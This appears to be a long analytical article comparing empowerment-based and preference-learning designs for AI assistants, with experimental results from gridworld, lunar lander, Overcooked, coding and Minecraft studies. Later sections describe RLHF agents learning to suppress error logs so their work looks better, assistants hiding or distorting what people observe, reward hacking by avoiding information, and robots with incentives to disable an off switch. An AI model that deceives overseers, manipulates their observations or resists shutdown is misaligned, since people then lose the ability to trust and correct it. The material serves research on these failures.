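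The experimenters tested goal inference with a short and a long list of candidate goals. The short list had two goals, and in some trials neither was the true goal. The long list had every space on the grid. The table also includes results for an assistant that knew the goal.

| Assistant | Success, corner | Steps, corner | Success, center | Steps, center |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Goal inference, short list with the true goal | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
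| Goal inference, short list without the true goal | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.30 |
| Goal inference, long list | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.80 |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% | 4.10 | 100% | 1.91 |

The step counts exclude failed trials, so the long list's average of 2.27 steps covers only the half of trials in which the person arrived. Those trials may have been the easier ones.

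The failures occur because the assistant has to put a block somewhere to free the person, and when it is wrong or unsure about the goal, it sometimes puts the block on the goal itself. The person walks up to the block and waits. This gives the assistant no further evidence about the goal, so it leaves the block there until time runs out. An empowerment assistant would move the block, because that gives the person more places to go. Du and colleagues point out that switching to empowerment when the person gets stuck, which would make the design a hybrid, would resolve the failures.

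The long list always contained the true goal, so a missing goal cannot explain why half of those trials failed. A better goal inference assistant could have learned from the person's waiting, since someone heading for an open space would normally keep walking. Suppose the assistant gives a 1 percent probability to the space under the block, and expects a person with any other goal to stand still only 5 percent of the time. One step of waiting raises that 1 percent to about 17 percent, and a second step raises it to about 80 percent. The assistant would then have good reason to move the block. A NeurIPS reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper asked exactly how the baseline updates its probabilities, which the paper describes in one sentence.

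The short list that omits the true goal is a real case of misspecification, so empowerment's advantage there is harder to dismiss. The size of that advantage depends on how many steps a failure counts as. In the center setup, goal inference takes 2.2 fewer steps than empowerment when the list includes the true goal. If a failure counts as the full 1,000 steps, empowerment has the better average once the true goal is missing in about 0.5 percent of cases. If a failure counts as only 20 steps, that threshold rises to about 27 percent.

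*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* repeated the task in 2024 with two, five, seven and ten blocks. With two, its effective-empowerment assistant eventually did about as well as Du and colleagues' method, though it learned more slowly. With more blocks, it did much better than the older method, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random. Goal inference and reward inference also failed on all but the easiest version. The perfect success rates from 2020 therefore depended partly on a grid simple enough for random simulations to give a good estimate of empowerment.

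Heitzig and Potham tested their power metric in another small gridworld, where a locked door blocks the person's way. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside. The metric treated every open space as a possible goal. A preference learner that gave every space the same probability would also have reason to open the door, so this proof of concept doesn't distinguish between the two approaches.

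### A hybrid copilot for a lunar lander

Du and colleagues' general formula adds empowerment to a reward that leaves out the person's goal, but their second experiment used a hybrid reward that included the goal. It used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot shared the controls and received a reward for landing at the right site, plus a bonus for the player's empowerment. The reviewer who asked about the goal inference baseline noticed this and wondered why the paper still described combinations of goal-oriented and goal-agnostic help as future work.

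The copilot couldn't see the flags, so it had to learn what would help from the lander's position and motion and the player's last 20 inputs. The baseline was the same copilot without the bonus. Du and colleagues first trained both versions with simulated pilots that had various faults. The table gives the percentage of successful landings, averaged over ten training runs.

| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
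|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Steers sideways but never uses the main thruster | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

The bonus helped most with the pilot that took wrong actions, where the baseline copilot did worse than no copilot. It made almost no difference with the pilot that repeated itself.

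Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each copilot, after 25 practice rounds. They didn't know how the copilots differed, and the experimenters balanced the order. The average success rate was 33 percent with the bonus and 17 percent without it, a highly significant difference. On a seven-point scale, participants agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 versus 5.55). They also rated it higher for leaving them enough control (4.7 versus 3.6), but that difference was not significant after a correction for the number of questions. Their comments suggest that the bonus made the lander steadier but gave them less control over the sideways thrusters. An assistant trained to increase people's influence over the outcome can therefore reduce their influence over individual movements.

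The benefit depended on the empowerment weight. In a search from 0.00001 to 10, the simulated pilots landed most often with a weight of 0.001. Higher weights made the copilot concentrate on stability, and if the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. This matches the earlier hallway example, in which a repeated bonus outweighed a goal rewarded only once. As the reviewer had recognized, landing means giving up the bonus, because the bonus was the variance of the lander's final position in random simulations, and close to the ground these simulations end in nearly the same place.

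Du and colleagues describe searching for a good weight only for copilots with the bonus, so the baseline may have had less tuning. More importantly, the baseline copilot already had a reason to work out where the player wanted to land, because it received the same landing reward. No bonus could raise the success rate of a copilot that already made the best possible use of its observations. The bonus helped because copilots trained for a few hundred rounds were far from that ideal. Du and colleagues had predicted that it would produce a useful assistant sooner. The result is good evidence for empowerment as a training aid, and it is compatible with the critics' view that a perfect preference learner would not need it.

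The bonus is also a rough substitute for empowerment. The same reviewer gave the example of a robotic wheelchair at a roadside. Taking the pedestrian crossing almost certainly gets the person to the other side, while crossing elsewhere in traffic has many possible outcomes. A measure based on variance might score the dangerous route higher, even though the extra outcomes don't come from the person's choices. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the measure assumes equal noise everywhere. On the grid, it achieved 99 percent success from the corner and 100 percent from the center, but took 8.79 and 6.71 steps, more than empowerment itself took.

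### Overcooked and the strength of the baseline

The 2024 experiments also used Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players pass ingredients and dishes around a kitchen. The assistant played with a simulated human, trained to imitate human play, and maximized the simulated human's effective empowerment. The assistant received the kitchen as an image, so it couldn't just count reachable states.

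Instead, it learned to score how likely a later state $s^{+}$ is, once with knowledge of the human's action $a_H$ and once without it. The difference between the scores estimates the assistant's reward,

$$r=\log_2\frac{P(s^{+}\mid s,a_R,a_H)}{P(s^{+}\mid s,a_R)},$$

where $a_R$ is the assistant's own action and $s$ is the present state. If knowing what the human did raises the probability of the later state from 25 to 50 percent, the reward is 1 bit. If the human's action made no difference, the reward is zero.

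The comparison included Du and colleagues' method, a reward learner that inferred the human's reward function from behavior, and an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the average game reward.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
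| Cramped room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

In the cramped room, effective empowerment beat reward inference by 52 points, but the random assistant also beat reward inference by 30 points. In the other two kitchens, the random assistant and reward inference scored about the same. A reward learner that is no more useful than random movement is too weak to represent preference learning in general. The more informative comparison is with the random assistant, which effective empowerment beat by 22 points in the cramped room, 13 with asymmetric advantages and 2.4 in the coordination ring. The table doesn't include an assistant trained on the game's actual score, which would have shown how much help was possible.

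In one episode from the coordination ring, for example, the assistant waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot, then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. Its objective is meant to make it follow the human's lead in this way. If the human only wanted to serve a dish soon, finishing the fuller pot might have helped more.

These assistants maximized effective empowerment alone, so the results are only indirect evidence about hybrids. The results suggest that effective empowerment can usefully guide an assistant when reward inference fails, but they don't show whether it would add anything when reward inference works.

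### Training without feedback

A more practical argument for empowerment is that it provides a training signal that takes little human effort. Learning preferences from comparisons requires people to judge outputs, and clarifying questions interrupt the person the assistant is supposed to help. Ellis and colleagues (October 2025) proposed that developers could train a coding assistant on ordinary programs, without ratings or tests of whether the code works.

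Their algorithm trains the assistant to write code only as far as the code is predictable to a language model. Starting from a random point in a program, it multiplies the probabilities the model gives to successive tokens (short pieces of text) until the product falls below a threshold. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.6, and the threshold is 0.80. The product is 0.86 after three tokens and 0.51 after four, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

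Entropy is connected to empowerment because the information that a person's next token carries about the rest of the program cannot exceed that token's entropy. If the token is easy to predict, its entropy is low and the person gives up little influence by letting the assistant write it. But a token that is hard to predict, such as the name of a variable, may also have little influence on anything that matters. The algorithm stops for the name just as it stops for a choice between two methods of solving the problem.

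In the simulated experiments, one language model played the programmer on 554 competitive programming problems while a smaller model made suggestions. The programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion and then added up to ten tokens. The table gives the share of programs that passed all their tests. The last column uses whichever baseline did best.

| Assistant model | Model playing the programmer | Trained for empowerment | Best baseline |
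|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Most of the gains are large compared with the standard errors of one to two percentage points, but the gain for Qwen3-8B with the Llama programmer could be due to chance. The results tables don't include the programmer working alone, so they don't show whether a poor assistant made its performance worse. The models are also small by 2026 standards. The model that played the programmer had written the solutions used for training, so its code was closer to what the assistant had learned from than real programmers' code would be.

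None of the baselines was trained on preferences. Some were untrained models, with or without a limit on suggestion length. The others had learned to copy the programmer's next 10, next 20, or a random number of tokens. The experiment therefore supports stopping at unpredictable points over stopping at arbitrary ones. It did not test how an assistant would do if it had learned from people's own judgments of when to stop.

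#### The study with programmers

Ellis and colleagues also had 18 people compare two coding assistants. One was trained for empowerment, and the other was Llama-3.1-8B without further training, with suggestions limited to 20 tokens. Each person worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each assistant, in random order. Fourteen of the 18, or 78 percent, preferred the assistant trained for empowerment. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives 0.031. With so few people, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 52 to 94 percent. Eleven people found the empowerment assistant's suggestions more relevant, which was not a significant majority.

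Participants accepted 8.08 percent of the empowerment assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.18 percent of the baseline's. The empowerment assistant made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333, so each person accepted roughly 17 from it and 21 from the baseline. They later deleted 9.56 characters per accepted suggestion from the empowerment assistant and 12.91 from the baseline. However, the baseline's suggestions were almost twice as long on average. If accepted suggestions were of typical length, people deleted about 22 percent of the text they accepted from the empowerment assistant and 16 percent from the baseline. Seventeen of the 18 participants nevertheless felt they had to delete the empowerment assistant's work less often. The reported results cover preference, acceptance and deletion, but not whether people solved their problems sooner.

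In this study, Ellis and colleagues set $\eta=4$, compared with 0.32 in the simulations. This lowered the probability threshold from 80 percent to 6.25 percent, and the assistant learned to continue as long as the whole stretch of text was above it. It could write through three 50-50 choices in a row, which together have a probability of 12.5 percent. The researchers chose this setting and the baseline because participants in a pilot study tended to prefer them. The training needed no feedback, but people's preferences determined how much the assistant left for them to decide.

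#### How much the cheap signal is worth

The training signal's cost advantage over preference learning is largest when people leave many records of what they did but few judgments of the assistant. Code completion may not be such a case, since users already judge suggestions by accepting or rejecting them. This small study alone recorded whether participants accepted each of about 9,700 suggestions. A company with many users could collect far more of these records in a day and train a preference learner on them at little extra cost.

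But acceptance is a flawed guide to usefulness, because a suggestion can look right and contain a bug. With Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer, the untrained assistants limited to ten tokens had higher acceptance rates than the empowerment assistants for all three models. With Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, for example, the programmer accepted 54 percent of the untrained version's suggestions and 32 percent of the empowerment version's. Yet only 16 percent of the programs written with the untrained version passed their tests, compared with 28 percent for the empowerment version. A preference learner that treated acceptance as its reward could have picked the worse assistant. Ellis and colleagues' signal avoids that error, though a preference learner could also reduce it by learning from whether people keep the code they accept.

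These results support using empowerment when better feedback is scarce, but they don't show that a fixed empowerment term should remain in the objective after better feedback arrives. A developer could train an assistant on predictable text first and on preferences afterward, much as language models learn to predict text before they learn from ratings.

### A stronger preference learner in Minecraft

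Laidlaw and colleagues (April 2025) provide the best evidence of what a preference learner can do when it tracks its uncertainty. Their assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft. The person can see a plan of the house, but the assistant has to infer it from what the person builds. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier assistance games.

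Both players gain 1 for each block that brings the building closer to the plan and lose 1 for each that takes it further away. If the assistant thinks a block belongs in an empty space with probability $p$, placing it has an expected immediate reward of $p-(1-p)=2p-1$. This is negative when $p$ is below one half, so the assistant has a reason to wait unless placing the block has later benefits.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did poorly at this task. It had to learn to predict the house and to act on its predictions at the same time, from a reward that also depended on what the human did. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. In tests with houses it hadn't seen, the basic version built 0 percent of the house and the best modified version built 7.2 percent.

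AssistanceZero separates prediction from planning. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next, and a search algorithm uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions. With the same simulated human, AssistanceZero built 27 percent of the house and reduced the human's building actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well when the experimenters switched off the search after training, so the advantage did not come from extra computation during the test.

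The baseline copilot in Du and colleagues' lunar lander study may have failed for the same reason as PPO, since it also had to learn a hidden goal and a way of helping from one noisy reward. If so, better planning, like AssistanceZero's, could have given some of the benefit that came from the empowerment bonus.

One modification to PPO also shows how a preference learner can go wrong. To reduce the noise, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by preventing the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself. The assistant does not have this incentive under the shared reward.

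They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants modeled on current language-model training. One was trained to predict human actions from 10,000 simulated building sessions and acted only on high-confidence predictions. The other was trained further to imitate an expert human assistant, with settings chosen from 540 combinations. All the assistants worked with a more realistic simulated human, and about 90 to 93 percent of each house was complete at the end.

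| Assistant | Human's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 245 | n/a |
| Predicts human actions | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After a player removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

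The Minecraft assistant that predicts human actions follows nearly the same principle as Ellis and colleagues' coding assistant, which does what the person would predictably do and stops when it is unsure. It saved the human only five actions, while planning with an estimate of the goal saved 66. This is only indirect evidence about the coding assistant, because the tasks differ and nobody tuned the Minecraft assistant's confidence threshold for empowerment. Still, the result suggests that an assistant limited to predictable steps can leave a lot of useful work undone.

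AssistanceZero's success depended on a large collection of houses and a realistic human model. The experimenters supplied the houses, so the assistant had learned what houses tend to look like before it worked with a player. They also recorded 18 building sessions by five people to make the human model. Models that assumed people choose nearly the best actions predicted real players poorly. The most useful model imitated the recorded players and also used planning. An assistant without such a collection of goals, or with a poor human model, might lose much of its advantage.

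The main comparisons did not include an empowerment assistant. Counting reachable arrangements of blocks would probably give such an assistant little guidance in this task, because adding a correct wall barely changes how many arrangements the player can reach in the next few steps. Effective empowerment or a suitable choice of variables might work better.

The experiment also lacked an assistant trained by RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that people would have had to compare single actions, more than half of which are movements, and that it is hard to judge whether a step left is more helpful than a step up. As a result, none of these experiments includes RLHF, the most common form of preference learning for language models.

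## Whether hybrids do better when human and assistant see different things

RLHF relies on people's judgments of an assistant's work, but people often see only part of that work. A coding agent, for example, may run hundreds of commands and show its user a short summary. Defenders of hybrid designs can argue that feedback from someone with a partial view misleads a preference learner, while a measure of what the person can do depends less on their judgment. The first claim has good support, but the second holds only if the measure accounts for what the person knows.

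### What each side cannot see

Partial observability covers three situations. In one, the assistant cannot see the person's goal. The lunar lander copilot, for example, couldn't see the flags that marked the landing site. This is ordinary uncertainty about goals, and it can arise even when the person and the assistant see the same world.

In another case, the assistant cannot see part of the world. Suppose a person walks to the kitchen because the study is locked, and the assistant doesn't know about the lock. With the same model and starting probabilities as in the earlier example, the assistant becomes 82 percent sure that the kitchen is the person's goal. But the person would have gone there whichever room they wanted, so the walk is no evidence of their goal. An assistant that saw a 50 percent chance that the study was locked would have been only 61 percent sure.

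An empowerment assistant avoids this mistake because it does not infer the goal. However, if its model of the building omits the lock, it treats the study as reachable and has no reason to unlock it. Both assistants can help only if their models include the possibility of a lock.

The defenders' claim matters most when the person cannot see what the assistant sees or does, because the person then has to judge work they haven't fully observed.

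### Feedback from a partial view

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF learns when the assistant sees the whole state of the world and the person sees only some observations of it. The person forms a belief about what happened and compares two runs by the total reward they expect each to have earned. The learning algorithm wrongly assumes that the person saw everything.

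With unlimited comparisons and observations that contain no randomness, RLHF favors the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\vec s\sim\pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\vec s'\sim B(\cdot\mid O(\vec s))}\big[G(\vec s')\big]\Big].$$

Here $\vec s$ is what actually happened, $O(\vec s)$ is what the person saw, $B$ is their belief about what happened, and $G$ is the total reward. The assistant therefore learns to make its work look good, which is different from doing it well.

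In their main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The person sees only a log. The driver is worth 1 point, a working CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, which makes a failure 1 point worse. If the installation fails with errors suppressed, the log looks the same as if the agent had installed the driver and stopped.

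Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and a person who sees such a log thinks there is a 50 percent chance it hides a failure. The average scores are as follows.

| What the agent does after installing the driver | True score | Score as the person judges it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

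RLHF trains the agent to hide errors, which makes the person overestimate its work. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation.

Making the person more suspicious doesn't solve the problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10 percent of the time, and the person is 90 percent sure that a short log conceals a failure. The agent should stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1 point, but the person estimates its value at −4.4. Trying CUDA with full logging is worth −2.5, and the person values it correctly, so RLHF teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail. This is overjustification, in which an agent gives up real reward to avoid being underestimated.

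Lang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, if RLHF settles on a policy that isn't truly optimal, that policy shows at least one of these two faults when compared with any optimal policy that RLHF rejects. They extend the argument to DPO. As evidence, they cite experiments by Denison, Wen and others in which language models learned to deceive evaluators who had limited time or saw only part of the work.

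#### Modeling what the person saw

A preference learner can try to correct for the person's partial view. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated person in four small cases, two involving CUDA and two involving another package. Standard RLHF chose a wrong policy in all four. A version given exactly what the person would believe after each log chose the best policy in three, although the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck.

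Even perfect knowledge of the person's beliefs can leave the reward uncertain. Their comparisons fit every total reward function of the form

$$\tilde G=G+G'+c,\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\vec s\sim B(\cdot\mid\vec o)}\big[G'(\vec s)\big]=0\ \text{ for every observation } \vec o,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ is a change in the rewards that averages out to zero whatever the person sees. For example, a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The comparisons reveal only the average value of those two successes, so the learner may give the one with suppressed errors an arbitrarily high value. More feedback on the same logs would never correct this.

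A hybrid could help when the human and assistant see different things, because an empowerment term might favor visible errors, which a person can respond to. But a preference learner could get the same result from a prior that people dislike concealed errors. Lang and colleagues prove that when the feedback is unambiguous, small mistakes in the model of the person's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred rewards.

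### Assistants that pursue the true reward

These failures occur because the assistant's training rewards approval. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistance games, where the assistant pursues the true reward instead of approval. In the paper's version, the person and the assistant each receive their own observations, and the assistant can influence what the person sees.

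In one example, the assistant installs CUDA on a remote machine that keeps no log by default, and succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the person does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant turns on logging, the person runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns on logging, even though this reveals its failures. More generally, Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant sees nothing the person doesn't, the two can do as well as possible without the assistant ever withholding observations.

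The argument from misleading feedback therefore applies to assistants trained on approval, and much less to assistants that solve the assistance game. An assistant that solves the game still has three possible reasons to limit or distort what the person sees, and an empowerment term helps with only some of them.

An assistant may remove options to pass on knowledge that the person lacks. Suppose a person is choosing from ten versions of CUDA, and only the assistant knows which two are compatible with the other software. A person who picks at random succeeds 20 percent of the time, but always succeeds if the assistant removes the other eight. If the empowerment term counts the available versions, removing eight lowers it from 3.3 bits to 1 bit, so a hybrid with a large enough empowerment weight would leave the incompatible versions in place.

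If the assistant could label the versions instead, the person would always succeed and still have all ten. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant has no need to hide anything if it can communicate with the person effortlessly and without limit, although they expect misunderstandings and the effort of communicating to matter in practice. An empowerment term would favor labeling versions over removing them, which helps if the assistant is wrong about compatibility. A preference learner that allowed for its own mistakes would favor labels for the same reason.

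The assistant may also distort observations to learn what the person prefers. In another example, a person picks one of two computers, and the assistant must later choose between one with an ordinary processor and one with a graphics processor. If both current computers have ordinary processors, the person's choice won't reveal which type they prefer. The assistant can make one of them look like a graphics machine and watch what the person picks. A pure empowerment assistant has no reason to do this, since it isn't trying to learn preferences, but a hybrid that mixes in learned goals does. Emmons and colleagues show that the incentive disappears if both sides can communicate freely.

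Finally, the assistant may withhold information to prevent mistakes. Suppose one of two command options is better by either 1 point or 7, with both equally likely. A manual tells the person which option is better and by how much, while a summary tells them only which is better. A Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta=1$ makes fewer mistakes when they expect a larger difference between the options. After reading the summary, they expect a difference of 4, choose correctly 98 percent of the time and earn 3.93 points on average. After reading the manual, they earn only 3.86, because they choose wrongly 27 percent of the time when the difference is 1 point. This result depends on the model of human error, since a person who always follows the manual would lose nothing by reading it.

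Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products. The person and the assistant knew different things about each product, and the assistant could hide some of the products. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products only lowered the reward. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which in effect made the choice for the person.

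Heitzig and Potham's power metric would not prevent this. If each product is a possible goal and the person chooses at random, they attain each goal 20 percent of the time, which gives −2.3 bits with $\zeta=2$. With one product left, the metric rises to 0 bits, so it also favors hiding four. Hiding them would lower channel capacity if the person could no longer choose a hidden product, but only because that measure doesn't account for the person choosing at random.

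### Two unlabeled doors

Suppose two unlabeled doors lead to a kitchen and a study. Both doors open, and the assistant knows which is which. The person doesn't, so they reach the room they want half the time. If the assistant labels the doors, the person always reaches the right room.

An assistant that maximizes expected success will label the doors, because labels raise the chance of success from 50 to 100 percent whichever room the person wants. It can do this without an empowerment term or a good estimate of the goal. Whether an empowerment assistant does the same depends on how its designer defines empowerment.

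| Measure, in bits | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Channel capacity given the true layout | 1 | 1 |
| Channel capacity given what the person knows, with outcomes recorded as left or right | 1 | 1 |
| Channel capacity given what the person knows, with outcomes recorded as kitchen or study | 0 | 1 |
| Effective empowerment, if the person wants each room half the time | 1 | 1 |
| Effective empowerment, if the person wants the kitchen 90% of the time | 1 | 0.47 |

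The usual definition of channel capacity starts from the true state of the world. If two doors lead to different rooms, a person choosing between them has a capacity of 1 bit, whether or not they know which door leads where.

To register it, the designer has to replace the true state $s$ with the person's observations $o$:

$$\mathcal{E}_\phi(o)=\max_{p(A\mid o)} I(A;\phi(S_T)\mid o).$$

As in variable restriction, $\phi$ keeps only the features of the outcome that count. If $\phi$ records whether the person ends up on the left or the right, they have 1 bit of empowerment even without labels, because they can choose a side. If it records whether they end up in the kitchen or the study, they have 0 bits without labels and 1 bit with them. The assistant therefore has a reason to label the doors only if its designer has modeled what the person knows and decided that the type of room matters.

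Effective empowerment can reward an assistant for keeping the person ignorant. Suppose two doors lead to two rooms, one of them a kitchen, and the person wants the kitchen 90 percent of the time. Without labels, they pick a door at random. Given the true layout, their choice determines which room they enter, so the score is 1 bit. With labels, they choose the kitchen 90 percent of the time, and the score falls to 0.47 bits even though they now always enter the room they want.

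If the person always took the left door when they didn't know which to choose, they would have 0 bits of effective empowerment without labels, so the assistant would gain by adding labels. Effective empowerment depends on how people guess, which has little to do with how often they succeed.

### What empowerment methods assume about observation

The effective-empowerment method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* assumes that the person and the assistant observe the same state. The calculation for the doors fits this assumption only if we treat the layout as part of that shared state and suppose that the person ignores it. The method also requires the assistant to observe the person's actions, which the paper says may be difficult in practice.

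The paper warns that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might engage in reward hacking, raising its measured reward without giving the intended help. For example, suppose a note on the fridge reveals whether the person will go to the kitchen or the study next, and each is equally likely. If the assistant reads the note, it can predict the person's next action, so that action adds 0 bits to its score. If it looks away, the same action adds 1 bit. The assistant can therefore raise its score by avoiding information, without giving the person any more influence. The paper leaves tests with partial observability of the human's state to future work.

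Heitzig and Potham go further in the supplement to their 2025 paper. Their main equations assume that people see the full state of the world and are uncertain only about how others, including the robot, will act. Those equations can reward a robot for labeling buttons that control its own behavior. But at the two doors, they give a person 1 bit with or without labels, because they assume the person already knows the layout.

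The supplement gives each person and the robot a memory of their own observations. They form beliefs about the state from these memories by Bayesian updating, and people choose actions based on their beliefs. The metric averages a person's chance of attaining each goal over the states they consider possible. With $\zeta=2$, the doors score −1 bit without labels and 1 bit with them, the same as in the earlier example of unlabeled buttons, so the robot has the right incentive.

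Heitzig and Potham also make the robot averse to uncertainty about what people know. If there is an even chance that the person noticed the labels, and $\xi=1$, their formula gives about −0.32 bits, while the alternative they considered gives about +0.32. The robot therefore has a strong reason to make sure the person has seen the labels.

The supplement's metric works well when people's beliefs are accurate. Suppose someone has switched the room labels and the robot knows it. If we model the person as trusting the labels, they appear to have 1 bit of power, even though they will always enter the wrong room. RLHF has the same weakness when it scores work by how the work looks to the person.

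A designer could instead calculate success from the robot's knowledge of the layout, which would expose the switched labels. But if the robot couldn't label the doors, it could raise the score from −1 bit to 0 by locking one of them, because the person would be certain to reach one particular room. Their chance of reaching the room they want would still be one half if they were equally likely to want either. Similarly, in Heitzig and Potham's example of unlabeled buttons, their metric ranks a robot that performs one task above one that secretly ties two tasks to the buttons and lets the person guess.

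They acknowledge a related danger, that the robot might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if those beliefs helped people attain more goals. They suggest penalizing the difference between how people expect one another to behave and what the robot predicts.

The supplement's version is also much harder to compute, because the robot has to consider every history of observations that a person might have. With only two possible observations per step, there are more than a million histories after 20 steps. Heitzig and Potham present this version as one of several possible extensions, and their gridworld experiment used the equations for the fully observed case.

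None of these four papers experimentally compares an empowerment assistant with a preference learner under partial observability. Neither Lang and colleagues nor Emmons and colleagues tested an empowerment assistant, and the Overcooked assistants saw the same state as the simulated human. A fair test would need to give both assistants the same model of what the person knows. The preference learner needs it to interpret feedback, and the empowerment assistant needs it to recognize that a door gives the person less choice when they don't know where it leads.

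## Where an assistant's deference comes from under each approach

When an assistant misjudges what a person wants or knows, the person can still correct it or switch it off, provided it lets them. To make an assistant defer, preference learning relies on its uncertainty about the person's goal, while Heitzig and Potham's power metric relies on the value it places on the person's options. Under either approach, designers can also add a rule that the assistant must defer.

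### Uncertainty about the reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyze a robot that tries to maximize a person's utility but doesn't know whether its planned action would help. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action is worth $U_a$ to the person and switching off is worth 0, so the robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

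$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi_H(U_a)\,U_a\big]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U_a],0\}.$$

Here $\pi_H(U_a)$ is the probability that the person lets the robot go ahead. Suppose the action is worth $+1$ with probability 0.6 and $-1$ with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.2 on average. A rational person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth $0.6\times1+0.4\times0=0.6$ on average. The robot gains 0.4 by deferring because the person's decision gives it information it lacks.

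If a good action is worth 1, a bad one −1 and no action 0, a robot that thinks its action is good with probability $p$, where $p$ is at least one half, gains $1-p$ by waiting for a perfectly rational person to decide. The gain falls to 0.05 when the robot is 95 percent sure and to zero when it is certain, at which point any chance of a human mistake gives it a reason to act without asking. If the person decides wrongly with probability $e$, waiting yields $p-e$ and acting yields $2p-1$, so the robot waits only if $e<1-p$, which means it thinks the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. At 60 percent confidence, it waits if the human error rate is below 40 percent, and at 95 percent confidence, only if the rate is below 5 percent.

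Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think that refusing to defer is sometimes right. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't show the child an off switch, because the goal is clear and the toddler can't judge the driving. For a robot whose belief about $U_a$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they separate the two sides of this tradeoff:

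$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi_H']-|\mu|\Pr(C).$$

$C$ is the event that the person overrides the robot's best guess, and $\pi_H'$ measures how much more likely the person is to allow the action as its value rises. The first term is how much the robot gains because the person's decision depends on the value of the action. The second is how much the robot would lose if overrides came at random.

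Making a robot less sure of itself can make it more deferential, but also less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. They assume that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when the human and the AI see different things, the AI may have an incentive to disable the switch even if the human is perfectly rational.

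#### Carey's objection

The incentive also fails if the assistant is uncertain about the wrong thing. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, illustrates this with a programming error. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is another name for the assistance game. An assistant chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2-52\theta$, which is 2 if $\theta$ is 0 and $-50$ if $\theta$ is 1. The person knows $\theta$, but the assistant considers both values equally likely.

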